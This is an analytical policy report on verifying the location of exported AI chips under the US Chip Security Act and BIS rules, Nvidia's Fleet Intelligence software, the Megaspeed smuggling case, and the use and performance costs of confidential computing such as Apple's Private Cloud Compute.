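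Huizenga's amendment weakens the verification requirement. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, so a reluctant department could limit the requirement by recommending very little.

In July, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The other two would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and negotiations with the Senate continued into the winter.

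Scott endorsed the three measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Bloomberg expected the package within days, but the final text had not appeared at the time of Faisal's report. The agreement is good evidence that the Chip Security Act will pass, but not proof, because Nvidia successfully lobbied a year earlier to have a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

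### Audits or pings

The June text permits several kinds of mechanism, and only one of them requires the chip to do anything.

| Permitted method | Source of the evidence | Signed reply from the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audit or inventory | An inspector at the approved site | Not required |
| Periodic company declaration | A US-headquartered company or another the department considers reliable | Not required |
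| Ping-based location verification | Timing by a trusted landmark server | Required |
| Another method or a combination | Whatever the department finds convincing | Depends on the method |

The second method, an "attestation" in the text, is a company's assurance that it can account for its chips, and it involves no signature from the hardware. A US company that uses this method must keep secure and continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Large American cloud companies could probably do this in their foreign data centres. If they do, a great many exported chips could comply without having to respond to a ping.

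It therefore matters who chooses the method, and accounts of the bill differ on this. The Heritage Foundation praises it for letting companies decide, while Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's version as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. The June text fits Rehman's reading better, since it allows the department to require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, the department could accept declarations from American cloud companies but require pings from small firms in countries with a history of smuggling.

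One clause could favour audits at first, because the initial rules must use techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, and Avellar and Grunewald expected ping systems to need about a year. Nvidia has since partly addressed this problem. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 November that neoclouds outside the US must use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are.

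Audits also have weaknesses that pings could remedy. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or short-notice, so an operator could prepare for them. At Megaspeed, the customer kept Nvidia's inspectors away from some of the boxes. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees followed chips from the factory to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to repeat for millions of chips.

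Some data centres, however, need audits. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which points to audits as the option for data centres that are not connected to the internet. A law that allowed only pings would exclude those customers or, more likely, force the department to grant exemptions.

An audit option would nevertheless weaken demand for technical tools, at least at first. In the earlier model, a company that satisfies the law with a declaration doesn't add to *n*, the number of buyers who have already adopted pings. The effect on price is modest, because even a network with only 20,000 chips would cost at most $625 per chip per year. A more serious problem is that BIS can learn very little from an unanswered ping if many legal chips don't answer either. The department could avoid this by requiring every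 connected chip to answer and reserving audits for offline sites and suspicious results, which is close to what CSET recommends.

The bill would also create demand for only part of the technology, because it does not direct the department to require any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. That helps the first use, since firmware can reach chips much sooner than a new design. But international agreements between rival states would require better protection against key theft, which may need new hardware, and the first use would do little to fund that.

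### Doubts about feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, but his claim fits Nvidia's later decision to require location software from some customers.

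Tech Policy Press made the broader objection that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. Ping-based verification does not require real-time tracking or a chip's exact position within a facility. A weekly check showing that chips are outside China would catch most long-term diversion of chips that stay online. The objection is stronger as a warning about interpreting the results, since a server in Singapore can confirm that a chip is nearby, but somebody still has to find out who rents it.

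### The dispute over back doors

Foreign customers may worry less about accuracy than about what else the software can do. CSIS asks whether technical controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology. An early example of this concern came in the summer of 2025, when China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's statement, which cited as evidence unnamed American AI experts who had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

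Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund replies that supporters of the bill want the same, and that the bill explicitly forbids such features. This is an overstatement, because the June version says only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require kill switches, functions that disable a chip outside a permitted area, or anything that meaningfully undermines security. The bill would not stop a chipmaker from adding such features voluntarily.

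Checking location by ping addresses China's concern about remote shutdown better than its concern about tracking. A ping cannot switch a chip off, and the server that sends it needs to learn only how long the reply took. But the purpose of the ping is to report the chip's location to a foreign government, which is what the Chinese regulator objected to. A buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf may accept that as a condition of getting the best chips. The buyer also has to trust that the firmware does nothing more, which an American law cannot show but an independent examination of the firmware might.

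Supporters argue that verification could still increase sales. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without it, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. It says location evidence could let BIS approve exports more often. Huizenga's amendment takes a small step in this direction by asking the department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A firm promise of easier licences would give chipmakers their own reason to pay for verification, as lower fees did for Visa's largest merchants, but a recommendation doesn't guarantee easier licences.

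Some of the bill's supporters would gain from it more directly. GeoComply sells location checks, and its report *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urged Congress in February to pass the bill and make location verification a core part of export control. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* markets the company's service for detecting chip smuggling. The company's support for the bill is not evidence that chipmakers or their customers would pay for such a service without a law. A company like this could also apply to become the certified third party that CSET recommends, so BIS would have to check both the operator's accuracy and its independence from the chip industry.

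## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: from optional software to a condition of supply

On 30 November 2026, while the Chip Security Act was still pending in Congress, Nvidia announced that some of its foreign customers would have to run Fleet Intelligence, software that can report where their chips are. Nvidia had introduced the software a year earlier as an optional maintenance tool.

### From option to requirement

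In December 2025 Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres keep their GPUs running. Operators would see power spikes, hot spots and failing parts at all their sites on one dashboard. Nvidia said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors, which China's regulator had suspected a few months earlier. The company confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but it would not discuss whether that could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

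Nvidia then made the software generally available in May 2026, free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre GPUs. Two neoclouds, Lambda and IREN, had tried early versions. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the software for catching failures and early signs of trouble. Nvidia did not promote it as a way to prove a chip's location.

On 6 November, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider without that status could presumably still buy chips from a server maker, so at this stage Nvidia was withholding only partner status.

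On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", so that they could verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia also named no penalty and left unclear whether the requirement covers an American neocloud's data centre in Malaysia. Most certificate authorities put off complying with Google's rules until the last moment, and neoclouds without a deadline have even less reason to hurry.

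### What the software can show

The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on every server that holds GPUs. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, errors and software versions and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can only read data, not change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check this.

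Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent also requests an attestation report from the GPU. Nvidia's service checks the report against reference values that Nvidia produces with each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. Because Nvidia produces these values itself, the service avoids one obstacle that remote attestation faced on PCs, where few vendors published them. But attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For older Hopper chips, such as the H100, the service collects health data without signed proof that the data come from a particular chip.

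Location depends on different evidence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a system that uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, which resembles the ping method. Voltgrid News cites CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. By the formula *d* ≤ 100*t*, that precision requires a round trip of at most 0.32 milliseconds, so the timing server would have to be in the same metropolitan area, but most export decisions need far less precision.

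Whether Nvidia can detect a relocated chip depends partly on which reply it times. Suppose a smuggler keeps a Blackwell chip in Shenzhen and runs the agent on an ordinary server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. The agent forwards each nonce to Shenzhen and passes back the chip's signed answer. If Nvidia times the signed answer, the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds, and the chip cannot pass as being in Singapore. If Nvidia times only the agent's response and checks the signature separately, the chip appears to be in Singapore. Nvidia has not explained in its announcements which it does. The smuggler could also alter the agent to send false temperatures, so a suspicious verifier shouldn't rely on anything the chip has not signed.

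The dashboard also lists only enrolled chips. A neocloud that bought 10,000 GPUs and enrolled 8,000 could have a perfect record for those 8,000. To notice the gap, Nvidia has to know how many chips the neocloud bought, but many chips pass through a server maker and a reseller first. Like a ping, the dashboard doesn't show who is renting a chip.

Nvidia and the operator both see the health data. In return for the free service, Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all users, which helps it predict failures. It may also learn how busy each neocloud's chips are, which is sensitive because Nvidia runs its own cloud service. BIS seems to have no direct access to the data. Nvidia describes a tool that customers use to verify locations for audits, which suggests that the operator produces a report when BIS asks for one. Operators can download reports from the service, but BIS would do better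 to get the results directly from Nvidia, since an operator could edit an unsigned file.

### The remote-access rule

Between the two November announcements, the US government changed its export rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that since 2009 BIS had not treated providing computing power over a network as an export. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

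The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

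The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is

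989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold is 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 H100s. It takes only about 330 of the newer B200 chips to reach it. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the limit is fairly low. BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop, and suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to complete shipments already in transit,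 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The same page cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that customers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule came out.

These two parts create demand for different tools. To comply with the remote-access limit, a data centre has to find out who owns its customers and add up the computing power they use. Fleet Intelligence does little to help with either task. It is better suited to the licence for the five countries, because an applicant must persuade BIS that the chips will stay where they are.

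### Where the pressure came from

The events of that month came so close together that the rule's effect is easy to overstate. The table's dates for Huang's resignation and return are based on *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 November | Press reports of the partner-status condition in Southeast Asia |
| 12 November | Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
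| 16 November | BIS files the remote-access rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstates Huang |
| 30 November | Nvidia announces the requirement for non-US neoclouds |
| 1 December | House members question Huang in private for more than 11 hours |
| 3 December | Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |

The partner condition came ten days before BIS filed the rule, so the published rule cannot have caused it. Nvidia may have seen the rule coming, since officials had long been working on it. But a company that wanted only to comply with the remote-access limit would have started by asking its customers about their tenants.

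Congress was pressing the issue of chip location through the Chip Security Act. If Representative Bill Foster is right that Nvidia's staff privately called the bill's demands feasible, the company already had the means to meet them but lacked a reason to. Foster also told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia would have good reason to offer a milder measure first. It announced its requirement the day before Huang was due to begin his appearances in Congress, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026).

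The scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose boxes Nvidia had struggled to inspect, made lawmakers and officials more impatient. News reports in November described a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang later acknowledged the relationship and denied giving the executive any sensitive information. The scandal also affected the rule. BIS normally drafts such rules itself, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. This matters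 for verification because BIS is the relying party that would have to act on the reports, and Commerce, its parent department, appears to have needed pressure to act.

Huang's testimony came after the requirement, though the prospect of testifying probably influenced the requirement's timing. He told the senators that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia had not mentioned that purpose when it announced the software a year earlier. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public when Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that this "was not a lie" and that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips, as Mollman reported. But he did not tell the senators how many chips had reached China. A location system should eventually supply that figure, although Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed six months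 before it announced the software.

Fear of Congress, sharpened by the scandal, therefore looks like the best explanation for Nvidia's decision. The remote-access rule mattered more to Nvidia's customers.

### Why customers installed it

Nvidia said on 30 November that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. It announced the requirement the same day, so customers must have enrolled most of those chips by choice, apart from any that Southeast Asian providers added in the hope of gaining partner status. Some customers did adopt the software for its operational value. Like disk encryption on a PC, it is useful to one operator even if nobody else installs it.

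The figure is small beside the number of chips in use, even though the product is free and useful. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped about four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwell GPUs, counting each Blackwell package as two. Fleet Intelligence would cover about 1.4 per cent of those seven million or so packages, and the true share is lower because Nvidia has sold many more since. Nvidia's cloud service alone uses hundreds of thousands of GPUs. However, six months is a short time for a new product, and large operators may prefer other monitoring tools.

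Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis report in *No Red Flags* that the firm's data suggest restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is about a million chips, or ten times as many as Fleet Intelligence monitors. Even if this one firm's estimate is several times too high, more chips were smuggled than Fleet Intelligence monitors.

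Nvidia can require customers to use Fleet Intelligence because its chips are scarce. A neocloud that hopes to receive next year's chips won't want to quarrel with Nvidia over a small program. But chips were also scarce in 2025, when the software was optional, so scarcity doesn't explain why Nvidia later began to require it.

For customers in the five named countries, the hope of a licence may now be a stronger motive than either. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia, has customers who passed its background checks and now face another layer of compliance. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence could help win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He did not mention temperatures or failing parts as reasons to use it. In the earlier model, the prospect of a licence raises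 *v*, the tool's value to a buyer when nobody else has adopted it, for the very companies that might otherwise not adopt it. But one reseller is weak evidence, and BIS has not promised to treat users of Fleet Intelligence any better.

A requirement that Nvidia imposes out of fear of Congress may also not last. Nvidia can drop it or stop enforcing it once Congress's attention fades, and no outsider would have the right to object. Demand that comes from licences wouldn't depend on Nvidia's choice, but it would still depend on US policy.

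### Licences in return for proof

The US government has tried this exchange several times, with varying demands for evidence. The most ambitious attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It allowed a large cloud company from the United States or a close ally to get one general authorisation to install chips in most of the world. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. A company with a million identical chips could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

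Such a condition gives a company a commercial reason to know where its chips are and be able to prove it. However, BIS might have accepted a company's own inventory, so companies could have relied more on spreadsheets than on signed replies. This was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it in the same document that introduced the remote-access limit.

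The Gulf deals replaced a general formula with individual bargains. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The approval depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements, but the department did not say in its short announcement what evidence would meet them. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the department had eased export controls for the Emirates. Good security may have helped, but so may investment and diplomacy, and a smaller buyer can't learn from these deals what it would have to prove. If the terms were public, suppliers of verification tools could design products to meet them.

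The rule for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026, is more specific. BIS moved from presuming denial to judging each application on its merits, provided that the exporter made several certifications, including that an independent third party in the United States would test the chips to verify their performance. This is a narrow claim that a laboratory can settle, like those in FIPS 140. The exporter also had to certify that the recipient had demonstrated "sufficient security procedures", which means vouching for its own customer on a question with no obvious test.

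The November rule also favours American companies. An exporter can ship to an American company's data centre in Malaysia without a licence, subject to reporting, while a Malaysian company with better records must apply for one. Nationality may be a reasonable guide to risk, but the rule gives the American company no reason to install location checks, and the Malaysian company can't know whether installing them would help its application. BIS could create much more demand for these checks by telling applicants that it would decide faster on chips with verified locations.

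### When the seller checks the buyer

Nvidia is in some ways the natural verifier, since it already controls the keys, the reference values and future orders. But it would be checking its own customers, and Megaspeed's history shows the risk. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

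Investigators have not yet established whether Nvidia knew of any diversion. But a sceptical inspector with no stake in the sales would probably have asked more questions in 2023. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, sees the case as a warning against leaving export enforcement to private companies.

Better evidence alone would not have been enough. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia put it on the no-sale list in June 2025. A condition of supply works only if everyone down the chain passes it on, so Nvidia would have to require server makers and resellers to refuse any neocloud that does not enrol. The 30 November announcement did not mention such a requirement.

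Nvidia has tried to strengthen its own supervision. In November it set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. The committee and the officer may well be strict, since another case like Megaspeed would be very expensive for the company. But they still work for the seller, and if they chose to excuse a failed check, outsiders might not hear about it.

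A free tool from Nvidia could also prevent an independent verifier from getting started. No neocloud will pay for an independent network of timing servers, however cheap it is per chip, if BIS accepts a free report. If BIS later wanted an independent check, there might be nobody to provide it. Nvidia's tool covers only Nvidia's hardware, so BIS would also need separate arrangements for AMD's and Google's chips.

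The free tool could equally make an independent check cheaper. Once the agent is on a server, much of the work of enrolling the chip is done. Anyone may also read and adapt the code. A certified third party could use its own servers to send nonces and time the signed replies, then report the results directly to BIS. Nvidia would still have to vouch for each chip's key, which would limit the check's independence, but the third party would see every failure at the same time as Nvidia. Operators would have to let someone besides Nvidia query their machines, and few are likely to agree unless BIS or Nvidia makes it part of the same requirement.

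## Confidential computing sold to protect data and models

Some customers already insist on querying machines they don't own, though no regulator requires it. A hospital that rents GPUs wants to know that the cloud company's staff can't read its patients' records. An AI company that runs its model in someone else's data centre wants to stop the owner from copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both can benefit from buying confidential computing, which includes attestation, even if no one else adopts it.

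Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. But a prompt sits in memory in readable form while the model processes it, as Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Whoever controls the machine can normally read the prompt then.

### How a client decides to release its secrets

On a server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the protected area starts as a virtual machine. Intel's TDX technology encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to alter that memory. The GPU starts in its own confidential mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the processor and GPU then encrypt the data they send each other, and Blackwell GPUs in the same server also encrypt the traffic between them.

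An AI company that wants to run its model on a neocloud's server can send the model encrypted and keep the key on a separate computer, called a key broker. The broker requests two signed reports from the server. The Intel processor's report identifies the software that the virtual machine loaded, and the GPU's report shows that the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip in confidential mode. As Nvidia describes the process, if both reports pass, the broker releases the key into the protected memory, so the host never has access to a readable copy of the model.

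A key broker makes the check hard to skip, because the model can't be used until the broker has accepted the evidence. But someone has to write the broker's policy, and a careless customer could write one that accepts any genuine chip running any software.

As with any attestation, the client has to trust the chipmakers, here Intel and Nvidia. The program inside the protected area might save a copy of every prompt, so the client must read the code or rely on someone who has. The client also has to trust that nobody will open the server to attack the hardware.

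### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built the most detailed public example of such a service for consumers. It introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that users of an ordinary cloud service cannot check a promise not to keep their data. For example, an engineer might add a log during an outage, and no outsider would notice. Apple therefore left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the Private Cloud Compute servers, so its staff have no routine way to read a request.

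For each release of the server software, Apple adds the hashes of all the code to a public log. As with Certificate Transparency, Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. When a user makes a request, the phone receives a short list of available servers. It checks each server's certificate, compares its attested measurements with the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. If a server runs unlisted software, the phone doesn't send it any data. The user doesn't have to do anything and probably doesn't know about the check.

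Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can look for code that leaks data. It may take up to 90 days after the log entry to do so, and a phone may therefore send data to a release that no outsider has examined. The log still commits Apple to that release, because the software it later publishes must match the hash. Researchers can run the server software on a Mac and read some of the source code. 9to5Mac reported that Apple would pay up to $1,000,000 for a flaw that let an attacker remotely run their own code on the servers.

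Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get physical access to a few servers, so it also makes it hard to target one person. An outside company relays each request to hide the phone's internet address, and the information that Apple uses to choose servers does not identify the user. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If there were 1,000 servers and a random ten could decrypt each request (both numbers are invented), an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most 1 per cent of requests and couldn't choose whose.

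Much of the hardware's security depends on people. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Staff inspect the server again at the data centre, watched by an observer from outside Apple, before it gets its certificate. Apple (2026) published Ernst & Young's audit of the controls on this process from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple chose and paid the auditor, as vendors did with the laboratories under the Common Criteria, but the audit at least covers how people handle the servers, which a signed hash cannot show.

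Soon after the launch, the security firm Trail of Bits raised a more basic problem in *PCC* (2024). It argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also makes the phone that does the checking. A user who suspects Apple has to hope that outside researchers would notice if Apple changed the servers or the phone.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Apple now had to protect its users' data on another company's machines, and it decided that standard confidential computing was not enough.

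Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the additional safeguards. Apple keeps a log of every piece of Google hardware in the service, so an unregistered server should stand out. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must rest on keys from at least two independent vendors, so a thief who extracted one vendor's key would still need the other's. Apple also inspects the software that runs outside the protected virtual machine, which confidential computing normally treats as untrusted and leaves unchecked. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the two companies made this outer software open source. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the early version lacked some of them.

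Apple presumably pays for this because privacy helps it sell phones. Its users get that privacy without having to understand or pay for a separate product. The expansion also brought money and engineering effort to parts that other customers can use, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the work will benefit all of Google Cloud's customers. In this respect, the expansion is closer to FIPS 140, whose modules suited many buyers, than to Blacker, which served a single network.

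Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025. WhatsApp's encryption keeps Meta from reading messages, so summarising them with an AI on ordinary servers would have broken the app's main promise. The WhatsApp app checks the server's measurements against a record that an outside company maintains, so Meta has less control over its record than Apple has over its own. Google's service for Pixel phones, Private AI Compute, followed in November 2025 and runs on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, so Google probably has to rely more on the system around the chips. All three companies control an app or device that can refuse to connect, an advantage few business suppliers have.

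### What businesses are buying

Sellers mention businesses with regulated data more than any other customers. In October 2025 Nvidia and the security company Fortanix announced a product for hospitals, banks and governments that want to run AI on sensitive records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fortanix and Nvidia team up to enable confidential AI* (2025). The announcement is good evidence that the two companies expect demand, but it shows little about how much exists.

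The demand became easier to see in September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both in public disputes about what customer data their systems had accessed and kept. Kerner reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere responded by adding confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running models on servers reserved for one customer. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data. It also plans to publish the software that serves the model, so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or export prompts. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's account of what the software does with their data.

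Customers worried about privacy have alternatives to confidential computing. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that some large companies limited their use of outside models. They wanted suppliers that promise to keep no data, or servers with no connection to outside networks. Such a promise costs the supplier almost nothing, and an isolated server keeps the data in the customer's own building. A customer who chooses either option produces no attestation reports.

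Model owners worry instead about their weights, their most valuable asset, which they have to send to somebody else's machine. On 21 October Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets the developers of leading models use whole servers at outside clouds, neoclouds and businesses while keeping the weights secret. 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina, lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support Nvidia's confidential computing, and says that Cohere plans to use the new version. According to Nvidia, Google has also previewed Gemini on Blackwell GPUs for customers' own premises.

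Protecting a model on someone else's machine is the commercial use most like AI verification. A hospital protecting its data in the cloud mainly fears a rogue employee or a hacker at the cloud company, but a model owner has to consider that the machine's owner may try to steal the model. Model owners could therefore fund protection that a regulator would also need.

The largest AI companies have shown interest in confidential computing. OpenAI called in 2024 for AI chips that keep model weights encrypted until they reach the chip, and Anthropic published work on a design for confidential inference in 2025. But both companies use chips from several makers. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and OpenAI has made deals with Broadcom and AMD. As elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them, so an AI company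 that buys protection only for its Nvidia servers gets only part of the benefit.

It is hard to tell how many customers use confidential computing. Nvidia's announcements list the companies that offer it but not the number of GPUs running in confidential mode. Surveys by sellers are not much help, because a company that has tried the feature once may count as an adopter, and buyers rarely say they don't care about security.

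Suppliers' terms suggest that confidential computing is still a specialist product. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, offers confidential mode only to customers who reserve machines in advance. The business software company Red Hat made one form of confidential computing on customers' own servers generally available but released the version for Nvidia GPUs only as a preview. Kerravala (2026), an industry analyst, observes in *Nvidia built the AI factory* that everyone in the AI boom agrees that security matters but few have put it first.

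### How much it slows the work

The slowdown depends on the chip, the software and the job. The table's H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), and its B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The H100 figures give the loss as a share of normal speed, so they are slightly lower than the paper's percentages, which divide by the slower speed.

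| Chip | Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Running a model with 7 billion parameters | 15% |
| One H100 | Running a model with 30 billion parameters | 17% |
| One B200 | Running a model, standard software | 35–39% |
| One B200 | Running a model, tuned software | under 1% |
| Four B200s | Running a large model, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Running a large model, tuned software | about 3% |
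| Eight B200s | Training a model | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates as fast as usual, but communication takes longer. Each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because it has to pass through an encrypted channel. In one test, a step that needed 181 instructions took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled them into one, the step took only 4 per cent longer. Tuning the software therefore removes most of the slowdown in running a model. It helps less with training, because the GPUs constantly exchange results and have to encrypt them all.

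In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Nvidia promises 98 per cent of normal performance. The B200 results support that figure for well-tuned software, but they come from employees of a company that sells confidential computing. Wang and colleagues, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, recommend 15 to 25 per cent spare capacity as a first estimate for similar H100 systems. Their larger model reached its maximum speed with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a customer who tested it only under light load would buy too few GPUs.

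Even a small slowdown is expensive. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour, a GPU rented for a full year earns $26,280. Losing 3 per cent of that would cost $788, and losing 15 per cent would cost $3,942. Even the smaller loss is several times what location checks would cost per chip if the network covered 100,000 chips. Confidential computing can still attract buyers because the customer who pays for it gets the privacy.

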